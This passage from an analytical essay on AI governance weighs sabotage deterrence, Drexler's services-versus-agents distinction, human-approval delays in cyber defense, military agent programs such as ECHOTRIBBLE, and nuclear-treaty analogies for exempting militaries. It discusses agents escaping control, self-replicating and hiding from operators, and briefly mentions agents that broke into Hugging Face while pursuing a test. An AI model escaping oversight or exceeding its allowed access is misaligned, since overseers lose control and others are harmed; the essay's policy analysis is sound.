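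Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that courts manage with vague words such as "reasonable". They accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work, and they expect rivals to clarify their red lines through continuing talks.

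Vagueness is probably tolerable when the act is as extreme as shutting down a country's electricity. The grid example is weaker evidence than it looks, though, since rivals may not have wanted to start a war anyway. A line between services and agents would be vague about ordinary behavior, because companies everywhere would run systems close to it. A government that threatened sabotage over every doubtful case would soon have to attack a rival's customer-service software or admit it was bluffing.

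Abecassis would move the line back to things that rivals can see, such as advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. This would make violations easier to detect, but it would also restrict the computing power that a defense built on AI services needs.

### Threats that can be deterred

The most serious objection is that the target can deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which they read as saying that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might believe that an American project would let the United States dominate them and still decide that attacking it was too dangerous. In the earlier example, the chance that they would follow through would fall from 0.5 toward 0.1, and Washington could then discount the threat of sabotage.

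Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM, unlike mutual assured destruction, doesn't depend on retaliation. A rival disables a project because it sees the project as an imminent threat, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear program. The rival doesn't need to admit responsibility, since a developer that expects sabotage may hold back even if no one could trace it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to come to see a bid for superintelligence as something close to an act of war, which would make sabotage easier to justify.

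Iran is an awkward comparison because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A nuclear power can retaliate whatever the saboteur calls its attack. Secrecy may help with small operations, but a victim that can't trace an attack may blame the wrong country, and no government could expect to hide a missile strike on a data center. It could help if both governments came to accept sabotage as legitimate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it, and one that doesn't could start a war by treating sabotage as an ordinary attack.

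If projects became resistant to cyberattack, missiles would be the main threat left, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider that situation dangerously unstable. They don't reject deterrence altogether, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they can't tell which risk is greater. They also value the extra time that even temporary deterrence could give safety research.

### Could a state with only services make such threats?

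The sabotage may not require agents. A cyber command could ask one service to find flaws in the software that runs a data center's cooling, another to write code that exploits them, and a third to estimate the effect on nearby hospitals. Officers would then decide whether to use the code. Each task has a clear end, so the work fits Drexler's model. The saboteur also chooses when to act and may have months to prepare, so requiring human approval is less of a handicap than it would be when defending against an attack.

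A threat can still be credible when people have the final say. Governments made nuclear threats throughout the Cold War without any autonomous agents. If leaders worry that a rival will doubt their resolve, they can arrange for a limited response to follow automatically. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, for example, could transmit launch orders if a nuclear strike had killed the country's leaders. Such a system performs one task under fixed conditions, so it is closer to a service than to an agent.

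The harder problem is that the holdout can attack data centers in return. States that depend on AI services for defense, hospitals and research would have many to lose, even if none of those data centers ran an agent. The holdout might even use MAIM's reasoning against these states by claiming that their automated research amounted to a bid for superintelligence. A services-only state would be at least as exposed as the holdout, and possibly more so if the holdout had spent years protecting its systems.

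The threat is probably most credible early, while the holdout's agents are too few or too weak to protect its networks. Later, its agents may fix flaws faster than foreign services find them. Early on, however, other governments would also have the least evidence that the agents are dangerous, so they would have to risk retaliation over a harm they could not yet demonstrate. Governments without nuclear weapons would have to take that risk relying on an ally's promise to defend them.

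### What nuclear weapons already deter

A nuclear-armed state in a services-only order would still have its nuclear weapons. Suppose a holdout considers using agents to help it invade such a state. It values the conquest at 100 units, and a nuclear response would do it 10,000 units of harm. If the holdout cannot hide the invasion, even a 5 percent chance of a nuclear response gives an expected harm of 500 units, so even a quite doubtful threat can deter the invasion. Such threats limit the worst things a holdout could do with agents, provided that the defender's weapons would survive a surprise attack.

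Wildeford and Delaney, like Fearon, doubt that a lead in AI would let one state disarm another, because the weaker side could probably harden its nuclear forces. The main worry is about forces that survive by hiding. *AI and ISR*, an essay on AI and military surveillance, points out that finding a mobile missile launcher means picking a faint signal out of a lot of noise, which machine learning does unusually well. It cites the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that new technology is making hidden weapons easier to find.

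But searching satellite images for launchers is a bounded task that services can do too, so the danger would exist even if every state gave up agents. The defender could use the same services to look for weaknesses in its own hiding places, but acting on what it found could be slow. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first of a new class of American missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. They suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, and acknowledge that this could start an arms race.

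Most countries have no nuclear weapons and would depend on an ally's. An ally's promise is less believable than a state's promise to defend itself, because the ally would be risking its own cities for someone else's. During the Cold War the United States stationed troops in West Germany partly to make its promise more convincing.

Nuclear weapons do much less to deter smaller attacks. Nobody would start a nuclear war over stolen designs or a disrupted hospital, and a holdout knows it. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly but spent decades spying, arming rebels and supporting opposite sides in wars. Generous and colleagues warn that AI could make cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons very hard to trace, which would make both detection and retaliation less likely. They also warn that small hostile acts using AI could turn a minor crisis into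 a major war, skipping the usual intermediate steps. A cautious holdout would try to avoid that by keeping each act small. If it used its agents for thousands of minor intrusions into hospitals, power companies and shipping firms, its main obstacle would be those networks' defenses.

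## Whether bounded services can match a military that uses agents

To hold off thousands of small intrusions, defenders have to respond to each one, often within minutes. A holdout's agents would choose their next step without an officer's approval. If the defenders' services had to wait for approval, the defenders could lose to those agents even with better software and more computers.

### Tactical speed and strategic quality

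Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. Tactical decisions are choices within a fight, such as when to launch an interceptor, and some must be made within seconds. Strategic decisions settle what a state is fighting for and how far it will go, such as whether to bomb bases in a third country.

He largely concedes the tactical half of the argument. Where AI makes better decisions than people, counting both speed and quality, he expects competition to drive people to hand those decisions over, as in missile guidance and financial trading. But a system can act very fast and still have a narrow job. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot. It does nothing else, and sailors decide when to put it in automatic mode. Although it fires by itself, it is a service as the term is used here,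 and a services-only order could allow it.

Drexler thinks strategy is different because the stakes are higher, there is usually more time, and people may disagree about what counts as a good outcome. He argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options, so leaders can benefit from its intelligence and still choose for themselves. Leaders in a hurry could scan a menu of options and pick one by instinct. They could also approve a strategy in advance that allows very fast action. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, but it provides for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler thinks surprises too large and sudden for either method would be rare.

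He also expects senior leaders to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", because each further decision they gave up would add risk and bring less benefit. In 2024 the American and Chinese governments pledged to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands, which gives his view some support.

The menu is the weaker of Drexler's two methods for acting quickly. A leader who picks from a list in ten seconds can't see which options the system left off. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet after its software classified the plane as a missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and accepted the classification. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov also had only minutes when his satellites reported five American missiles, but he correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. A quick human decision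 can help only if the person has some reason to doubt the machine and is willing to act on it.

Advance approval is more convincing, but Drexler's claim that great surprises are rare assumes that nobody is trying to cause them. A holdout could order its agents to look for situations that its rival's approved plans do not cover.

### Why people turn tools into agents

The best-known argument against relying on bounded systems is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A "tool AI" gives people information or recommendations and leaves them to act. Gwern argues that people will turn such tools into agents because agents perform better.

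Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to outperform AI tools that only make recommendations. The first is that a person who has to read and carry out each recommendation is slow and expensive, so a firm that removes the person will outcompete a firm that doesn't. The second is that an agent can learn more effectively, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the time. Gwern therefore expects agents to become better than tools even at the analysis people wanted tools for.

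Google's data centers followed the path that Gwern describes. In 2016 a system from its subsidiary DeepMind recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and the operators applied them. The operators found this too much work, and by 2018 the system was adjusting the equipment directly, within limits the operators had set, and they could take back control at any time.

This example supports Gwern on approvals, since within two years the operators stopped approving each change. But the system still controls only cooling, and removing the approvals did not give it a lasting goal beyond that job. Many of Gwern's agents are bounded in the same way. For example, a program that decides which Go moves to examine is an agent in his sense, and Drexler would call it a service.

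Drexler also has a partial answer on learning. He points out that the developer of self-driving cars collects experience from the whole fleet, trains an improved version centrally and tests it before release, instead of having each car learn individually. A fleet of a thousand cars gathers experience a thousand times as fast as one car. A military could improve its services this way without letting any of them choose what it learns. But useful experience of war against agents may not exist until such a war begins, and a central process that tests every new version might then be too slow.

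Gwern and Drexler therefore agree that competition will remove people from routine decisions, but they disagree about how far up the chain of command this goes. Nobody has enough evidence yet to settle that disagreement.

### The case for guardian agents

One reader, replying to Drexler, sees the same pressure as a reason to build agents deliberately. The reader expects people to create powerful single agents anyway, because they will be attractive first in business and later in war. Defenders would then need "guardian" agents, with goals the defenders trust, that could complete their decision cycles as quickly as hostile agents.

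Military writers call this cycle the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide and act. The American fighter pilot John Boyd developed the idea, partly to explain why some pilots win dogfights. A pilot who finishes the cycle sooner changes the situation before the opponent responds to it. The concern is that a collection of services would take longer over every cycle, because its parts have to pass work to one another and to people.

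The reader also doubts that extra intelligence would make up for the delay. Armies have limited data about war to learn from, so a moderately superhuman system might already do about as well as the data allow. The remaining differences would be speed and coherence, meaning one consistent plan across all fronts, in both physical and cyber warfare, throughout a conflict. Both would favor a single agent with all the information. The reader makes an exception for psychological warfare, which moves slowly enough that services could keep up.

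Another participant in the discussion objected that armies test their weapons before accepting them, and that a system that keeps modifying itself can't pass such a test because it would soon differ from the version engineers tested. On this view, a commander would use such a system only when already losing. The first reader answered that self-modification isn't necessary, since a fixed model with all the relevant information and permission to act would have the advantages that matter.

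That answer weakens the case for guardian agents as much as it supports it. A fixed model given permission to act and a task that ends would be fast and coherent without pursuing any lasting goal. Services also don't have to be small, separate programs, so one model could see the whole battlefield during a bounded task. The delay depends mostly on how often the system has to wait for a person.

### How much time approvals cost

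Suppose a hostile agent has broken into the hospital's network, and the defenders' AI needs thirty steps to expel it. It has to find the way in, cancel stolen passwords, isolate infected machines and so on. Each step takes 10 seconds, and each human approval takes 5 minutes. The total time is

(number of steps × time per step) + (number of approvals × time per approval)

The defenders have several ways to arrange the work:

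| Arrangement | AI's working time | Waiting for people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with no approvals | 5 minutes | None | 5 minutes |
| Approval at every step | 5 minutes | 150 minutes | 155 minutes |
| Approval at two strategic decisions | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| The same two decisions, approved in advance | 5 minutes | None | 5 minutes |

Of the 30 steps, 28 are routine. The two strategic decisions might be whether to disconnect the network that serves the infusion pumps and whether to break into the foreign server behind the attack.

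If the intruder needs an hour to reach the patient records, the system with two approvals expels it in time, but the one with thirty does not. If the intruder needs only ten minutes, even two approvals during the attack take too long. The defenders then need either an agent or a decision made beforehand, such as a standing rule that the pumps go offline and nurses set them by hand.

Waiting for approvals matters more as AI gets faster. If every step took one second, the agent would finish in 30 seconds and the system with two approvals in ten and a half minutes. The gap would still be ten minutes, but the agent would be 21 times as fast instead of three times. An attack that once took an hour might take six minutes, less time than the system spends waiting for approvals.

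The number of officers matters as well. If a thousand such intrusions arrived in a day, two approvals for each would take about 167 hours of officers' time, or roughly 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. Approval at every step would take more than 300 officers. If all the attacks came at once, the last hospital in line would wait eight hours for the 21 officers to get to it.

The example also assumes that the system can contact a person. Software inside an isolated enemy network may have no outside connection, and a drone may lose its link to jamming. A state can then either approve the mission in advance or abandon it. This may push armed forces toward autonomy even in slow operations. Neither Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy nor the argument about decision cycles fully covers this case.

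### Whether two approvals still make a service

The system with two approvals is a service because it stops when its task is done, and an agent because it chooses most of its own steps. Drexler's self-driving car is both in the same way. A services-only order would allow the car, so the useful question is what keeps the hospital's system bounded.

A service is bounded partly because its task has a definite end. The hospital's system finishes once the intruder is gone, but an army expects to be under attack all the time. If the army used saved notes to carry work from one run to the next, the loophole that would trouble inspectors, it would in effect have an agent with a standing order. Drexler himself warns that connected services might develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended.

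The harder problem is knowing which decisions are strategic. The hospital's administrator can list two of them in advance, but in unfamiliar situations the AI itself has to judge when to involve people. At step 17, for example, it may isolate an unlabeled server that turns out to run the blood bank. If the system doesn't recognize that the step is important, it will proceed without approval. If it requests approval for every step that might be important, the 15 minutes start to grow toward 155.

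It would be reasonable to call a system a service if people set the limits on the 28 routine steps beforehand and can stop the system at any point. By that test, the hospital's system remains a service as long as its limits cover unlabeled servers. A military network contains many more unlabeled servers, and almost all the servers in an enemy network are unlabeled.

### What studies have measured

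No public trial has compared a force that uses agents with one limited to services. The closest evidence comes from studies of how to divide work between AI systems, and between AI and people.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams of agents organized in several ways. It tested 180 combinations of model, task and organization, all with the same tools and matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parallel parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

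These results partly support the guardian argument. Passing work between components does harm performance on a long chain of dependent steps, and expelling an intruder is partly such a chain. But defending thousands of networks looks more like the financial analysis. The percentages can't be applied to war, because the teams consisted only of AI agents and no enemy was trying to disrupt them.

The best evidence on human approval is an older paper, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

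This suggests that requiring human approval at every tactical step could make a defense slower and less accurate once AI is better at those steps, while requiring it for decisions that people still make better than AI could improve the defense. That is close to Drexler's position. But the experiments date from before mid-2023, and most measured accuracy. An officer who stops a system from mistakenly hitting a hospital once in a thousand cases would barely change average accuracy, yet preventing such rare mistakes is a large part of why armies want approvals.

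### What the American military is building

American programs range from tools in daily use to plans. The clearest example of a service is NimbusAI, which US Army Cyber Command runs on its data platform for defending networks. According to *Speed as a Weapon*, a June 2026 Army account on EIN Presswire, soldiers used to search the data for threats themselves, but now the software finds the threat and the soldier decides how to intercept it. An Army captain said one analyst can now do the work of many, though the Army gave no measurements.

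The same command has also started using agents. Its Task Force Lexington, formed in April 2026, trains them for particular jobs, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. According to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*, they already help to search networks for intruders. The command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said it had not let any agent accept risk on its own. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that a person checks all of the agents' work for now, and that the command intends to gradually give them more autonomy as they prove themselves.

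Officers justify the widening mainly by speed. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey said the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries work at machine speed. Project Griffin, for which the Army was choosing two contractors in October 2026, would let agents respond to attacks on Army networks without someone having to get to a keyboard immediately. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, on the premise, a wave of "thousands of autonomous attacks". Eubank said it was still unclear whether people were ready to let the agents act. Griffin is therefore close to the hospital example, and the Army hasn't said how many approvals it will keep.

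ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command program intended mainly for attack, goes much further. Sam Biddle of The Intercept revealed it in October 2026 from documents the Army had sent to possible contractors, and Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarizes them. An agent would enter an enemy network, find its targets, disable or delete them and then erase itself, ideally before the victim noticed. In one scenario shown to vendors, soldiers load the agent onto a laptop, and it finds other devices and builds copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Operators could set triggers for what to attack and where. Otherwise the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight" and report back as little as possible.

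No working version of the Army's program is publicly known. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* describes it as in early prototyping, with an assessment event for proposals on October 6 to 8. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, worried that such an agent might pass through an American water utility because the enemy had set up its controls there, and shut the utility down too. As with the hospital's unlabeled server, a routine step could contain a strategic decision. William Marcellino, a RAND researcher, said that today's public AI lacks the knowledge of the world that a young marine uses to decide not to shoot. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had orders only to pass a test, which makes his doubt more serious for agents with orders to attack.

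The Pentagon's plans for command itself are less detailed. Its January 2026 AI strategy includes a project called Agent Network, which covers AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The project fits Drexler's account of strategy if these agents only suggest plans, but not if they also carry them out.

Most of the money and attention goes to drones and other autonomous vehicles. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to be led by a four-star officer, according to Navy Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) reports a $54.6 billion budget request for the existing Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $226 million.

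The command does not exist yet, and its target date is October 1, 2027. According to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president could create it under existing law, although its commander would need Senate confirmation and some of its planned budget powers may need legislation. Until then, an interim effort, Project Agincourt, will decide which systems to expand based on competitions, exercises and combat. That could produce evidence about autonomous weapons, but mainly about those with narrow jobs, such as drones that find and hit a target. The effort's leaders gave no date for operational tests in their October 19 letter, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

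### What China's purchase requests contain

China publishes less about its programs, but the People's Liberation Army advertises for suppliers. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analyzed thousands of public purchase requests from the past three years. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they found plans for drone swarms that autonomously identify and track targets and coordinate attacks. Other requests covered cyber defense, small robots to disable satellites, underwater vehicles to help track American submarines, and deepfakes.

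A purchase request is evidence of what an army wants, but it may never lead to a working weapon. Many of these requests have short deadlines, which the researchers read as a strategy of cheap, rapid experiments. They also stress that the Chinese army has little combat experience and lacks much of the data that military AI needs. Russia's experience is a reason not to take such plans at face value. In 2014, its military planners set a goal of making 30 percent of its combat power autonomous by 2025, but the armed robot vehicle it tested in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed its targets.

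The requests for decision support bear most directly on Drexler's argument. Chinese officers already use AI to simulate battles and model an enemy's behavior, and that is a service. But the researchers write that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and fear that events in a fast war would overwhelm them. They might use AI decision systems in place of weak and inexperienced officers. Drexler could then be right that senior leaders will keep their authority, but there might be no one between them and the weapons to exercise judgment, as Petrov did.

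*Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a New York Times report in The Indian Express, cites a stronger claim from two American officials. They said that China and Russia are experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions on its own. The claim needs some caution because the officials were unnamed and were describing rivals.

### Narrow weapons and general agents

The programs are easier to compare by stage and by how much the AI decides:

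| System | Stage in October 2026 | What the AI does | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| NimbusAI, United States | In use | Finds threats; a soldier chooses the response | Service |
| Task Force Lexington's agents, United States | In use under supervision, with training continuing | Defined cyber jobs; a person checks the work | Bounded agents |
| Project Griffin, United States | Choosing contractors | Responds to attacks on Army networks | Bounded agents; approvals undecided |
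| ECHOTRIBBLE, United States | Early prototypes | Enters enemy networks, copies itself, disables targets | Nearest to a general agent |
| Agent Network, United States | In development and testing | Plans battles and supports strikes | Unclear |
| Drone swarms, China | Requested and under development | Find and attack targets together | Narrow weapons |
| Lancet drones, Russia | In use in Ukraine, with more autonomy in development | Pick targets while circling | Narrow weapons |

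None of these programs is known to have produced a general agent with an open-ended goal. The autonomous systems closest to the fighting are narrow, and so are the weapons that have mattered most so far. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, and many of those drones still have human pilots. This fits Drexler's prediction that military competition would mostly call for bounded systems, but the support is weak because capable general agents are very new, armies buy slowly, and governments keep their most advanced cyber programs secret.

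A state limited to services could plausibly keep up in missile defense, where bounded automatic weapons have worked for decades, and in defending its own networks against attacks like those it has prepared for. Its disadvantage would be greatest in long operations inside enemy networks, where the situation is unfamiliar and nobody can be reached for approval. The size of that disadvantage would depend on what its lawyers accepted as a service.

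ECHOTRIBBLE would be a difficult case for a services-only order. It would have an assigned target and delete itself afterward, so a government could describe it as a bounded task. But it would also choose its own route, copy itself onto other people's machines and tell its operators almost nothing, so they could not approve or stop anything it did. If the order allowed such weapons, it would give up little in cyberwar, but each member would be building software that behaves much like the rogue agents the order is meant to prevent. If the order banned them, generals who expect to face a holdout's agents would soon ask for an exemption.

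## Exempting militaries while acting jointly against rogue agents

A military exemption would let armed forces build and use agents that were banned for everyone else. The great powers would leave one another's arsenals alone and cooperate against escaped agents and the gangs that use them. The main attraction is that nobody would have to force a nuclear power to give anything up. A state that would refuse a complete ban could still join, and it would have reason to help, since an escaped agent could attack its hospitals as easily as anyone else's.

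Governments have taken this approach to nuclear weapons twice, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and in UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004. The resolution requires all states to keep such weapons away from private groups but does not restrict the states' own weapons.

### Who may keep nuclear weapons, and what the others received

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states keep nuclear weapons if they had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the IAEA check that they were not diverting nuclear material from power plants and laboratories into bombs. The five did not have to accept inspections, though each later opened some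 civilian sites voluntarily.

In return, the treaty confirmed every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members with the technology promised to share it. Under Article VI, all members, including the five, also agreed to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on new nuclear states has worked fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Of the four that the treaty doesn't recognize as nuclear states, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and North Korea left. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have the bomb, because some that could have built one, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection.

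The promise of disarmament has fared much worse. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because of the end of the Cold War and deals between Washington and Moscow, but none of the five has given up its weapons. The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, which gave the other members some leverage, and in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. In 2000 the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals but set no date. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

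The reductions may now be over. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (Ozimek, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, 2026). Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. But they gave no timetable and announced no talks on cutting arsenals (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump said at the meeting that giving up the weapons is not easy. Non-nuclear states can reasonably conclude that the three powers care more about the limits on others than about their own promise.

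### Keeping weapons from private groups

The treaty binds governments, but a metallurgist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, got around it. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. After building up Pakistan's enrichment program, he ran a network that sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

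The Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540 that April, making it binding on all states. States may not help private groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. They must make it a crime for such groups to make, own or use the weapons, account for and guard the materials, and control exports. The resolution leaves states' rights and duties under the existing weapons treaties unchanged. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favor, which would have been much less likely if the resolution had restricted its own nuclear weapons.

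A committee collects reports from governments and matches states that need help with states that offer it. It has no inspectors and can't punish anyone. More than 180 states have sent it at least one report, but governments write these reports themselves, and a law against smuggling does little if customs officers don't enforce it. Some governments, including India's, also objected that 15 Council members were writing laws for the whole world.

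A version for AI agents could require every state to make it a crime for private groups to run general autonomous agents. States would also have to guard the weights of dangerous models (the trained parameters needed to run them) and know who rents large numbers of chips. This would help when a government shelters an agent, because a government that ignored requests to shut the agent down would be defying a binding order. The same vetoes could still block any punishment of that government.

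The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A company that builds an agent for an army has lawful authority, so it would be exempt. If the agent escaped onto strangers' computers, it would presumably lose that authority, though the diplomats who wrote the definition in 2004 did not have software in mind. The same program could therefore go from permitted to forbidden without a change to its code, and unlike a nuclear warhead, it could leave the army's control without anyone stealing it.

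### Three ways to write the exemption

Suppose a cyber command takes the model behind the hospital's guard, trains it to stay hidden in foreign networks, and gives it standing orders to keep its access to them. An exemption could treat this agent in one of three ways.

With an unlimited exemption, the command may do whatever it likes, and the ban applies only to private groups. This arrangement is closest to Resolution 1540.

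Under an exemption limited by use, the command may build the agent, but a person has to decide on major actions, such as shutting down a power grid.

Licensing requires the command to declare each version of the agent and the machines it runs on, accept a limit on the number of copies, and let rival states inspect all this while it inspects theirs. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile plants in a similar way.

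| What can go wrong | Unlimited exemption | A human decides major actions | Licensing with mutual inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves take the weights | Each army chooses its own security | No protection, since thieves ignore the rule | Common security standards, but inspectors become another way to leak |
| An agent escapes | Other states may not know it exists | The rule no longer governs the escaped copy | Other states may recognize it and know how to stop it |
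| Contractors spread it | Depends on each state's contracts | Depends on each state's contracts | Licenses can limit who holds copies |
| States without the privilege resent it | Severe if only some states qualify | Much the same | Milder if any state can qualify |
| A government turns it on its own people | No limit | The person deciding may be the one misusing it | Rivals probably won't be allowed to inspect domestic use |

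### Stolen weights and contractors

Armies and intelligence agencies have already lost control of software weapons. The US National Security Agency built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tool.

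A stolen agent could be more dangerous than a stolen tool, because the agent would supply much of the skill needed to use it. In the earlier worked example, the gang had about a 10 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If a stolen military agent made each unit of the gang's resources ten times as effective, the defender's effectiveness, k, would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 and the gang's chance would rise to about 63 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but an exemption for states could weaken the defense against rogue actors in this way even if they gained no computers.

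Using defense contractors increases the number of people who can leak. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at a division of the American company L3Harris that makes hacking tools, pleaded guilty to selling at least eight components of those tools to a Russian broker. The company had built them for the United States and selected allies. The leaked Army documents on ECHOTRIBBLE contained no model weights, but they show how many people a government involves before it chooses a supplier.

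Companies also want more than one customer. The Israeli firm NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware to many governments, and journalists reported in 2021 that some clients had targeted reporters, activists and politicians. Because the buyers were governments, a rule that prohibits only private ownership would not have stopped any of these sales. A licensing system could forbid contractors to keep model weights or sell versions abroad, but it would make development slower and more expensive, and contractors and generals would probably object.

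### When an exempt agent becomes a rogue actor

A military program may spread beyond its target even if no one steals it. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program, through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world within hours and shut down systems at the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug company Merck. It also reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Unlike NotPetya, an AI agent might pursue its own goals and adapt when defenders found it.

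Armies also want the features that would make an escaped agent hard to catch. An agent sent into enemy networks has to hide, spread to new machines and work without contact with its operators. An army can't switch off an agent in a foreign network the way OpenAI switched off its own agents. It could build in a secret command that shuts down every copy, but an enemy who found the command would use it too. An expiry date would be safer if the agent could not change it.

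The cooperation that the exemption is meant to secure may break down when a military's own agent escapes. That military knows best how to find the agent, but to help others it would have to reveal how the agent hides, which flaws it uses and perhaps which friendly countries' networks it had been in. Under an unlimited exemption, the military has a strong incentive to say nothing and hope that the agent dies out. The victims may then mistake the escape for an attack and retaliate.

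Licensing would help most if a military agent escaped, because other states would already have a description of it and might have tested ways to block it. But those states could also block it in a war. A military would therefore be tempted to license its ordinary agents and hide its best ones, whose escape would matter most. As a compromise, a neutral body might keep the descriptions sealed until an agent escaped. Both sides would have to trust that body, be unable to break into it, and agree on what counts as an escape.

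### States without the privilege

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could easily define which states were exempt, because a nuclear explosion is hard to miss and the cutoff date had already passed. No comparable event shows that an army has acquired agents. If the exemption went to every army that had agents by some future date, governments would hurry to build them before then. If it went to every army, nearly 200 states could have agents and only private groups would be barred from having them.

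Licensing could accept any state that met the security standards instead of using a fixed list. That would be fairer, but each new program adds another chance of a leak or escape. Suppose each program has a 1 percent chance per year of losing an agent, and the programs are independent. Five programs would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one loss in ten years, and twenty would have about an 87 percent chance. Strict standards might lower the yearly risk, but each of the twenty programs would need a yearly risk of about a quarter of a percent for their combined risk to match that of the five.

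States without an exemption would also want something in return. The obvious offer is access to the best defensive services, such as the ones that find flaws in hospital software. These states would need that access because the exempt states' agents might attack them. They would also want it guaranteed, because safety filters can block defenders, as they did at Hugging Face. But the nuclear bargain had trouble with this kind of sharing. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI services are even easier to convert into agents than civilian nuclear technology is to convert into weapons.

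A promise of protection might persuade some governments, but others will remember Ukraine. It gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s after the United States, Britain and Russia offered security assurances, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Whether Ukraine could have made those weapons usable is disputed. Even so, a government deciding whether to leave agents to its larger neighbor will notice that Russia kept its nuclear weapons.

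The Shenzhen declaration won't have helped, because it included a pledge to uphold the immunity of state officials from international courts. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, summed up the declaration's pushback against courts and norms as "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer" and told Reuters it was the most interesting aspect, according to The Korea Times.

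### Use at home

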